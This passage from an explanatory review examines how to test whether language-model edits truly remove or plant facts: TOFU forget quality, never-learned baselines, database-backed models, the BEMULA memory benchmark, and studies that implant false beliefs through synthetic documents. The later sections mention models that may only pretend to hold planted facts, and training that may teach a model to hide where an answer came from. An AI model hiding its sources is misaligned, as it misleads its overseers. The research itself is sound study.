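where each probability is adjusted for the answer's length. A low ratio means that the model favours the right answer. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares the two models' ratios over all the questions. It plots a cumulative curve for each model, finds the largest vertical distance between the curves and converts it into a p-value, called *forget quality*. Above 0.05, the test cannot tell the models apart. With 10% of the authors to forget, the p-value was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ for a model that had not unlearned anything, while retain models compared with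 one another scored between 0.77 and 0.99.

The p-value depends on the number of questions as well as the gap between the two models, so a high p-value does not show how close they are. With 40 questions (two authors), a model can pass when the curves are about 0.30 apart, but with 400 questions they must be within about 0.10. A model that writes gibberish can pass too, because it gives right and wrong answers similarly low probabilities, so Maini and colleagues also measure the model's general usefulness. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) moved forget quality to an appendix because the score was so sensitive, and often so low, that methods were hard to compare.

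Other studies use the retain model as a target. *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) compares methods at the point where their ROUGE score on the forgotten authors matches the retain model's. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) describes runs that reached the best possible forget quality and then got worse because further training moved the model away from the retain model. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports forget quality and a large fall in ROUGE, but a lower ROUGE score is an improvement only until it reaches the retain model's score.

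### Why real facts seldom have a baseline

To build the same comparison for Harry's school, a developer would have to find every page that states it and retrain the model from scratch without those pages. Maini and colleagues avoided this by adding their facts in a short extra round of training. This is a weakness if facts added that way are easier to remove than facts learned in the original training, as Deeb and Roger suspect.

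The tester must also decide which facts to include in the comparison model's training data. TOFU leaves out everything about an author, so its retain model has nothing from which to infer one missing detail. If an edit removes only Harry's school, the comparison model should still be trained on his house and his friends, and it could often infer the school from those. If the tester instead used a model trained on nothing about Harry, a perfect edit would look incomplete, because the tester would mistake inferred answers for stored ones.

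A tester can roughly estimate how low the score should be. For a recent event, she can use an older model whose training ended before the event. For an older fact, she can replace the subject with an invented one and ask, for example, where a made-up pupil in Gryffindor goes to school. The share of "Hogwarts" replies shows how often the model can guess the answer from the rest of the question, but not how often it could infer the answer from other facts about Harry Potter.

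### A normalised score

Given a baseline, the tester can calculate how much of the original model's advantage over it remains:

share remaining = (edited − never-learned) ÷ (original − never-learned)

A result of 1 means the edit changed nothing, and 0 means the edited model does no better than one that never learned the fact. The following example uses invented percentage scores.

| Questions | Original model | Edited model | Never-learned model | Share of advantage remaining |
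|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 90 | 5 | 10 | −6% |
| Implicit | 90 | 40 | 30 | 17% |

The raw probe gap of 35 points overstates how much of the fact has survived, because a model that never learned it would score 30 on the implicit questions. Only 10 of the edited model's 40 points are above that baseline. The original model scored 60 points above it, so about 17% of its advantage remains.

On explicit questions, the edited model gives the old answer less often than a model that never knew it. This is *over-suppression*, and in a privacy case it can leak information. For example, a model that knows nothing about a person might pick each of four possible employers about a quarter of the time. If the edited model almost never picks one of them, anyone who asks often enough can identify the removed employer.

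A reliable score takes more data than it may seem. If each figure came from 100 questions and the two models' answers were independent, the 10-point difference on implicit questions would have a margin of error of about 13 points, so the share remaining could be anything from zero to nearly 40%. The result is even less stable when the original model barely beats the baseline. If they score 35 and 30, a one-point error in the edited model's score changes the result by 20 percentage points. Retain models trained from different random starting points also differ a little, so averaging several is safer.

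A score near zero does not prove erasure, because an edit that blocks retrieval on every test question would get the same result. A positive score relative to a comparison model is more informative than a raw score. If the comparison model knows the same related facts, neither guessing nor re-derivation can easily explain the difference. Wang and colleagues used a model never trained on the facts as their comparison, and the gaps they found are too large to explain easily in either way, even with some doubt about their baseline.

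### Deleting facts from a database

A different kind of model makes it possible to delete a fact and check that it is gone. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) trained models to look facts up in a database instead of recalling them. Later work calls these *limited-memory* language models. Before training, another model marks the facts in the text and inserts a lookup before each one. In a sentence about Napoleon's birth, for example, a lookup of his birth date returns 15 August 1769. Training does not reward the model for predicting the returned value. The date appears again in the sentence itself, but the model can copy it from the lookup.

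Zhao and colleagues make their model unlearn a fact by deleting its database entry. When the task was to forget 5% of the authors in TOFU, this method passed the forget-quality test without making the model less useful. *Co-LMLM* (2026), which describes a later model of this kind, reports the same result for its own deletions.

It is less certain that the weights hold none of the facts. On T-REx, a set of statements with a missing word, a model with 382 million parameters completed 58.1% correctly with the database and 38.5% without it, while an ordinary model of the same size completed 52.0%. Some missing words are easy to guess, such as the profession "actor" in a statement that calls a man born in 1968 "an Indian". In another test, 31.9% of the facts in the model's biographies were correct with the database and 12.8% without it, compared with 14.0% for the ordinary model. Zhao and colleagues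 stress the large drop, but a model with no facts in its weights should arguably do clearly worse than one that has to store them there.

Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, traced where the remaining answers come from. In July 2026, they reported tests of the same 382-million-parameter model under three conditions:

- The fact is in the database, and the model can look it up.
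- The fact and its listed aliases are gone, but the model can still search the rest of the database.
- The fact is gone, and lookups are off.

A correct answer in the last condition must come from the weights or from luck. If the model answers correctly only when it can search, it is getting the answer with the help of something else in the database.

They used facts from Zhao and colleagues' database to build twelve small databases, four each about countries, politicians and sports. They tested 2,038 entries with six wordings each, or 12,228 combinations. With lookups off, the model gave the deleted answer in 14 of them (0.11%). With lookups on, the result depended on what else was in the database. The last column excludes three of the twelve databases because they hardly worked even before deletion.

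| Database | Contents | Still correct after deletion | Without the databases that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | Facts from Wikipedia | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Base | One plain entry per fact | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| Alias | Facts under alternative names | 6.2% | 9.1% |
| Collision | Similar entries with different answers | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Noise | Other entries with the same answer | 13.6% | 20.7% |

After (United States, capital, Washington, D.C.) is deleted, for example, a search in a Noise database could still find an entry that gives Washington, D.C., as the seat of the country's government, and the model then copies the answer from it. Raeesi and Roed conclude that how much survives depends on the retrieval graph, meaning the entries a search can reach and how they relate to one another. The system was set to return the nearest entry even when none was similar enough to the query, which probably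 raised the figures.

### Six wordings of one question

Raeesi and Roed also conclude that wording has little independent effect. Between 6.1% and 9.9% of answers survived deletion, depending on the wording, but these figures are averages over all databases, including some where deletion failed and others where almost no answers survived. The table shows the results for the Noise database about countries, where most answers survived. The scores measure word overlap with the right answer, out of 100, and the examples show how each wording would ask about the singer Geri Halliwell.

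| Wording | Example | Before deletion | After deletion | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | What is Geri Halliwell famous for? | 63.1 | 46.7 | 74% |
| Reworded | Can you tell me what Geri Halliwell is famous for? | 56.9 | 38.3 | 67% |
| With context | The direct question, after a note that the user is writing a profile of her | 67.0 | 38.9 | 58% |
| Fill in the blank | An instruction to complete "Geri Halliwell is famous for" | 43.9 | 32.8 | 75% |
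| Continuation | "Tell me about Geri Halliwell", then the start of the sentence | 87.8 | 35.4 | 40% |
| With examples | The direct question, after two other questions with answers | 30.9 | 24.1 | 78% |

The share left ranges from 40% to 78%, so wording matters in this database. The contents of the database matter more, because the Noise version about sports kept only about 4% of its answers, compared with about 35% for countries. The finding does not cover implicit probes. All six wordings are explicit, since they name the subject and ask for the relation, and the audit did not include multi-step questions.

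The score of 0.11% with lookups off may be too low to reflect true removal. Raeesi and Roed write that the model behaves much like one that had never seen the facts, but they did not test such a model. One of their examples asks for Michael Jordan's sport, and a model with no information about him would sometimes guess basketball. When lookups are off, the database returns "unknown", which may make the model less likely to guess. If so, the score is below the never-learned baseline and can't show that the facts are absent from the weights.

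### The same question with and without a request to forget

*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced BEMULA, a benchmark for chat agents with a separate memory that lasts from one conversation to the next. As part of its scoring, BEMULA checks that the system could give the answer in the first place.

Each of its 50 invented conversation histories has two versions, which are identical except that the user asks the agent to forget something in one and makes small talk instead in the other. The tester then asks the same question after both. For example, if a user has asked the agent to forget her plan to study critical care nursing, the question is "In which field do I plan to continue my education?" The agent gets credit for forgetting only if it answers correctly in the version without the request and says that it doesn't know in the version with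 it. An agent that never stored the plan gets no credit because it fails to answer correctly in the version without the request.

The benchmark tested six memory systems and an agent that kept the whole conversation in its prompt. It made 135 requests to forget, and no system fully complied with more than two of them (1.5%). With GPT-5.6-Luna as the underlying model, Mem0 recalled 89.7% of the facts not covered by a request but got credit for forgetting only 8.5%. Many systems had no way to delete a stored entry when a user asked in conversation. Requests to replace a fact went better. The two stronger underlying models gave the new answer at least 61.9% of the time. But the old value usually stayed in the store and appeared in answers to indirect or misleading questions, much as a fact's original object can survive a model edit.

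Pairing prevents false credit, but it can understate forgetting. Suppose an agent recalls 80 of 100 facts without a request to forget, and after one it says it doesn't know 50, including the 20 it never stored. The paired score is 30%, but the agent has forgotten 30 of the 80 facts it had, or 37.5%. The benchmark scores resistance to attack the same way. Xie and colleagues infer from the 35.7% score of LangMem, the most resistant system, that it leaked the fact in about two thirds of attacks. But an attack that failed both with and without the request also counts against the system, so the real leak rate may be lower.

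Pairing also leaves out the never-learned baseline, which would need a third version that omits the fact itself. The version without a request corresponds to the original model in the normalised score, and the version with a request corresponds to the edited model. In the nursing example, the user also mentions working three twelve-hour shifts a week, so an agent that had never heard of her plan might well guess nursing. The benchmark allows for inference in 13 requests about conclusions that the user never stated, such as how long she has lived in her home. The agent may either delete the facts behind the conclusion or keep them and withhold the conclusion, so passing does not require erasure.

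### From databases to weights

The methods of these two studies apply to edited weights better than their numbers do. A tester can ask an edited model and its original the same questions, and count only the facts that the original contained. She can also try to block one source of an answer at a time, as Raeesi and Roed did by turning lookups off. The nearest equivalent in a network is to disable particular attention heads or layers, but these also help produce other facts, so a wrong answer afterward may only show general damage.

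The low figure for answers from the weights does not apply to ordinary models, because Zhao and colleagues trained their model not to store the facts there. An ordinary model learns a fact from many texts and may store it in several places, with no list of entries to check after a deletion. Something similar to the leftover answers in the Noise databases can occur in weights, since related facts can lead back to the one removed. But we can infer little about how often a network will combine two facts from the rate at which a search finds a similar entry.

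Limited-memory models could still help calibrate implicit probes. A tester could delete a fact, confirm that no copy remains in the database, and ask indirect questions that the model must answer from related entries. If the weights had never held the fact, the score would measure how often the model re-derives or guesses the old answer after a true removal.

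## Whether the model acts on the edited fact

Most of the implicit probes so far are still questions about a fact, though indirect ones. A practical task, such as addressing an envelope to Harry Potter in term time, is instead a job the model can't do properly without the fact. Such tasks are the implicit probes closest to how people use a model. They are also the most demanding, because the model has to identify the fact as relevant without being told.

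Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave tasks like this to models in which they had planted false facts. They wanted to know whether a model treats a planted fact like something it learned in its original training. They call the degree to which it does so *belief depth*, and they measure three aspects of it:

- *Generality*: the model uses the fact in tasks and reasoning that are only indirectly related to it.
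- *Robustness*: the model keeps to the fact when it reflects on its answer or when someone challenges it.
- *Internal similarity*: the model's activations for the planted statement resemble its activations for true statements.

### Four classes of fact and three methods

Slocum and colleagues grouped 24 false facts by how plausible they would be to a model. The cutoff in the table is the date when the model's training text ends.

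| Class | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 (they voted against this) |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |

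(The published list seems to give the true version of at least one fact in the first class, an attack on Minnesota lawmakers that did happen in June 2025.)

The researchers planted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, using three methods. The first was *prompting*. Another language model, Claude, wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation), and the researchers kept the most effective one. The second was AlphaEdit, the locate-and-edit method from the earlier tests.

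The third method, *synthetic document fine-tuning*, starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the false fact is true. A language model then writes 40,000 documents that support this description, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. The researchers train the target model on these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Each synthetic document begins with a marker that the target model does not learn to predict, which makes the model less likely to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.

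### Baking at 450°F

One of the egregious facts is that professional bakers heat the oven to 450°F (about 230°C) for cakes, instead of the usual 350°F (about 175°C). An explicit probe would simply ask for the temperature. Slocum and colleagues also used three kinds of implicit probe:

1. *A task.* The model writes code for a smart oven. A program with a cake setting needs a temperature, so 450°F in the code shows the new fact and 350°F the original one. Code that leaves the temperature to the user shows neither.
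2. *A causal implication.* The model answers a question about temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakeries. Hotter ovens might call for stricter rules, but advice to wear heatproof gloves fits both temperatures.
3. *An estimate.* The model estimates what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. To use the fact, it has to reason from the baking temperature to wear on the ovens, and from wear to cost.

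Another version of Claude judged whether each reply fitted the false fact or the true one. Prompted models and models trained on synthetic documents both used the false facts in tasks at a high rate, except when those facts were egregious. Both also used the false facts when reasoning about implications and making estimates. AlphaEdit did poorly on all three kinds of probe.

Scores for events after the cutoff should be interpreted differently, because even the unedited model often gave the false version. The real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, were surprising, and in most of the false versions they did not happen. A model could therefore give the false answer by guessing the more likely outcome.

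It can be hard to tell from the published replies whether a model used a fact. One subtle falsehood is that traders unconsciously favour prices that follow ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When asked to improve a trading program, the prompted model and the document-trained model both built this theory into their plans. The AlphaEdit model's plan also used Fibonacci price levels, but this is no evidence that the edit worked, because real market analysts use such levels and the request mentioned that traders cluster their orders around certain percentages.

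In another test, the models estimated the tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology and quantitative finance. The document-trained model estimated $66 million, the prompted model $23 million and the AlphaEdit model $23.4 million. The prompted model cited the false theory as a reason for interest in such programmes, but the AlphaEdit model reached almost the same total without mentioning it. These are single replies, but they show that a model can mention a fact in an estimate without the fact changing the result much.

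The scoring rule for estimates has the opposite problem. The judge counted a reply as using the false fact only if it contained specific false details, not if the estimate merely shifted in the direction the false fact implied. A model that assumed 450°F without saying so and estimated a higher maintenance bill would get no credit, so the test partly measures whether the model mentions the fact.

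### Under challenge

Slocum and colleagues then put pressure on the models in three ways. They told a model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They showed it a text containing the false fact and asked what was wrong with it. They also had Claude argue against the fact over four turns.

| Test | Prompted model | Document-trained model |
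|---|---|---|
| Practical tasks | Uses most false facts, but not egregious ones | Uses most false facts, but not egregious ones |
| Told to doubt its training | Much less likely to give the false fact | Slightly less likely to give it |
| Asked to criticise a false text | Tends to reject the false fact | Usually misses the error, except with the least plausible facts |
| Four-turn debate | Often abandons the false fact | Keeps to it in most classes |

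In the Kansas example, the prompted model first answered that the amendment had passed. When asked to criticise that answer, it correctly said that 59% of voters had rejected the amendment, a fact that prompting had left in the weights. The document-trained model gave a muddled criticism of a detail about a six-week abortion ban and repeated that the amendment had passed. The AlphaEdit model answered that the amendment had been defeated when it was told to doubt its training.

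The comparison is not quite even, however, because a prompted model has both the false fact and the challenge in its context, and may reject the fact because the challenge is the newer instruction. With the other two methods, the false fact is in the weights, so there is no earlier instruction for the challenge to override.

Longer reasoning made little difference to the document-trained models. Slocum and colleagues planted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning, and encouraged it in four ways to reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens. None of these consistently weakened the false facts, and the model switched between the false fact and the true one during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

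Detailed evidence had more effect. When a simulated web search returned a full account of the true version, the document-trained models shifted away from the false fact much more often. But unedited models shifted about as far toward the false version when the search returned the false account. This control shows that authoritative text can override genuine knowledge too, so a planted fact that gives way to it is not necessarily shallow.

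Document-trained models may also only be playing along with the false fact. Slocum and colleagues tested this by telling an unedited model to pretend that the fact was true, then putting it in situations where a false answer would cause real harm. The unedited model dropped subtle falsehoods and false recent events much more often than the document-trained model did. This is evidence against simple pretence, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that role-play and sensitivity to context remain concerns. It adds that checking whether a model holds a planted belief is essentially the same problem as checking whether it holds any other belief.

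### What the activations show

Slocum and colleagues measured internal similarity by training a linear classifier on activations from layer 35, using 200 true and false statements about which category something belongs to, such as company or artist. They applied the classifier to the false and true answers to questions about each planted fact. They counted an edit as successful on a question if the classifier marked the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

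Prompting and synthetic documents both scored high, except on egregious facts. So a prompted model can pass this test and still abandon the fact when challenged. Slocum and colleagues write that the internal representations of prompted facts indicate that the model "knows" they are false, but this classifier's results give little support for that claim.

Their support comes from a stricter test. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and also used 20 facts they had not planted. They trained a classifier to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 facts, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each fact. Because the training examples now included planted falsehoods, the classifier could use any difference between them and true statements.

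This classifier caught most of the planted falsehoods, including most of those planted with synthetic documents. It missed all five facts planted this way from after the cutoff and three of the five from before it. The planted true facts served as a control, since a classifier that only detected synthetic documents would have marked them as false too. When the researchers left the true facts out of the training, the classifier caught more of the false recent events.

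A difference in activations does not necessarily mean that the model disbelieves the edited fact. The synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web pages, and the classifier seems to have relied partly on features related to how normal something is. The classifier also does not show whether the model uses the detected information.

### A follow-up with facts in the prompt

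Sutradhar and Roger (2026) reused many of these tests in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new training run for each set of facts, so they tried to train a single model that would accept any fact placed in a labelled field of its system prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact in that field before each document, and tested it on facts not used in training.

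Their scoring is stricter in that a reply counts only if it acts on the false fact and never names the prompt as its source, even in the written reasoning. On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9% of the time. The figure rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after training on 10,000. When the original model acted on a false fact, it almost always named the prompt as the source. Some of the success of prompting in the earlier study may therefore have come from replies that openly followed the prompt. A judge would miss this if it checked only which fact a reply matched.

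The new model did almost as well as models trained on documents about only the fact in question when tested on causal implications and estimates, except for events after the cutoff. It did worse on questions that assumed the true fact, and when a user insisted twice that it was wrong. The gap between using a fact and defending it appears here in a second study, with a different model.

Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for using the false fact without mentioning the prompt. Its scores rose on several tests, but they warn that the model may only have learned to hide the source. Separately, they used a *Jacobian lens*, a refinement of the logit lens that translates activations in the middle layers into words, to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" came up. Even before the extra training, these words came up as weakly for a false fact in the labelled field as for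 true facts. This internal measurement disagreed with the results from challenging the model.

They also found that the original method, which trained models on documents about one false fact, made them worse at telling real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts. This suggests that a planted fact might survive a challenge partly because the model has become more credulous. However, the lens still picked up signs of falsity when these models dealt with false facts they had not been trained on.

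### When direct questions and tasks disagree

In most of the earlier tests, models gave the new object when asked directly but revealed the original when asked indirectly. A model trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law did the reverse. It used this law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when explicitly asked to criticise a text that stated it.

That request was leading because it told the model that the text contained a false belief. The Kansas model reported a spurious error in response to a similarly leading request, and an inverse-cube law is an obvious candidate for the error in a short text about gravity. Asking the model to find the error in a correct text about the inverse-square law would show how much of the result comes from the wording of the request.

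A different experiment by Slocum and colleagues gives cleaner evidence that two edits of the same fact can perform similarly on explicit probes but differ widely on implicit ones. They kept the number of training documents at 40,000 and varied how diverse the documents were. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of a single description. Greater diversity hardly affected the model's answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved the model's use of the fact in indirectly related contexts.

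*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports a gap in the same direction. Training on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the sentiment of a model's answers to direct questions, but not its behaviour in practical tasks. This may be because an attitude to factory farming doesn't determine what to do in a given task, whereas an oven program needs a specific number.

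### How the scoring affects the comparison

The judge in the main study could label a reply ambiguous, and Slocum and colleagues excluded those replies from the score. Suppose that, of 100 programs for a smart oven, 20 use 450°F, 5 use 350°F and 75 let the user set the temperature. The score would be 20 out of 25, or 80%, even though only 20% of the programs used the false fact. Sutradhar and Roger avoid this problem by dividing by the total number of replies.

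For causal implications, the judge usually counted a reply that did not mention the false fact as agreeing with the true one. A low score on that test could therefore mean that the model used the original fact or used neither. For events after the cutoff, the unedited model declined to answer about half of the open questions, and the document-trained model declined about a fifth. The scores exclude these refusals.

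A model may also mention a planted fact because training has made the subject unusually prominent. Document-trained models brought up their planted subject somewhat more often than unedited models, even after the researchers added the marker and the web pages. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that using fewer synthetic documents or adding unrelated text reduced a similar bias in the activations, but also affected how much the model's answers agreed with the false fact. Asking the model about unrelated subjects would help show whether it applies the fact only where it is relevant or brings it up everywhere.

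AlphaEdit's poor results need a further qualification, because the method replaces one object with another in a short sentence, while each fact in this study was a story several paragraphs long. Slocum and colleagues had Claude split the story into single claims and rewrite them for AlphaEdit. Short claims lost the context that connected them. For example, "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" does not identify the amendment. Longer claims disrupted the edit, because the vector at the end of the subject also carries information about the words before it. The appendix also describes changing a single layer, whereas MEMIT changes several.

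Using more rewrites of each claim did not consistently help. The results are good evidence that AlphaEdit is a poor tool for planting a whole story. They are weaker evidence about edits such as changing Harry Potter's school, where the new fact fits into one sentence. A fairer comparison would plant a one-sentence fact with both methods, then give both models the same tasks.

### Planting a new fact and removing an old one

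Belief depth measures how well a model has adopted a new fact, not whether the original has been removed. For example, a model can adopt a false fact about an event after its training cutoff, even though it has no original fact to remove. For older facts, a model may hold both versions and favour the new one. In one reply about cakes, Qwen3-32B described 350°F as common advice but chose 450°F. The original temperature was evidently still available to the model, though the model might have relearned it from the synthetic documents.

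The follow-up study is a clearer case because Sutradhar and Roger tested their model on facts its training had not covered, so nothing had removed the original versions. They also chose the training settings so that the model did not become more likely to accept false facts when the labelled field was absent. When the field contained a false fact, the model used that fact in tasks and showed few internal signs of treating it as false. A model can therefore score well on both measures while the original fact is fully intact.

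A classifier that marks the original answer as false doesn't show that the model has lost that answer either. A historian of science can describe an abandoned theory in detail without believing it, and a model could likewise keep the link between cakes and 350°F while treating it as false.

The distinction matters in practice because, as Sutradhar and Roger note, researchers have used synthetic documents to replace dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods. A model that gives the wrong recipe in every task may still contain the right one. To test for removal in the oven case, one could ask the model what temperature an old cookbook would recommend, count the replies that give 350°F, and compare the result with the never-learned baseline. One could then train the model further on unrelated text and check whether 350°F returns, as in the tests that change a model's weights.
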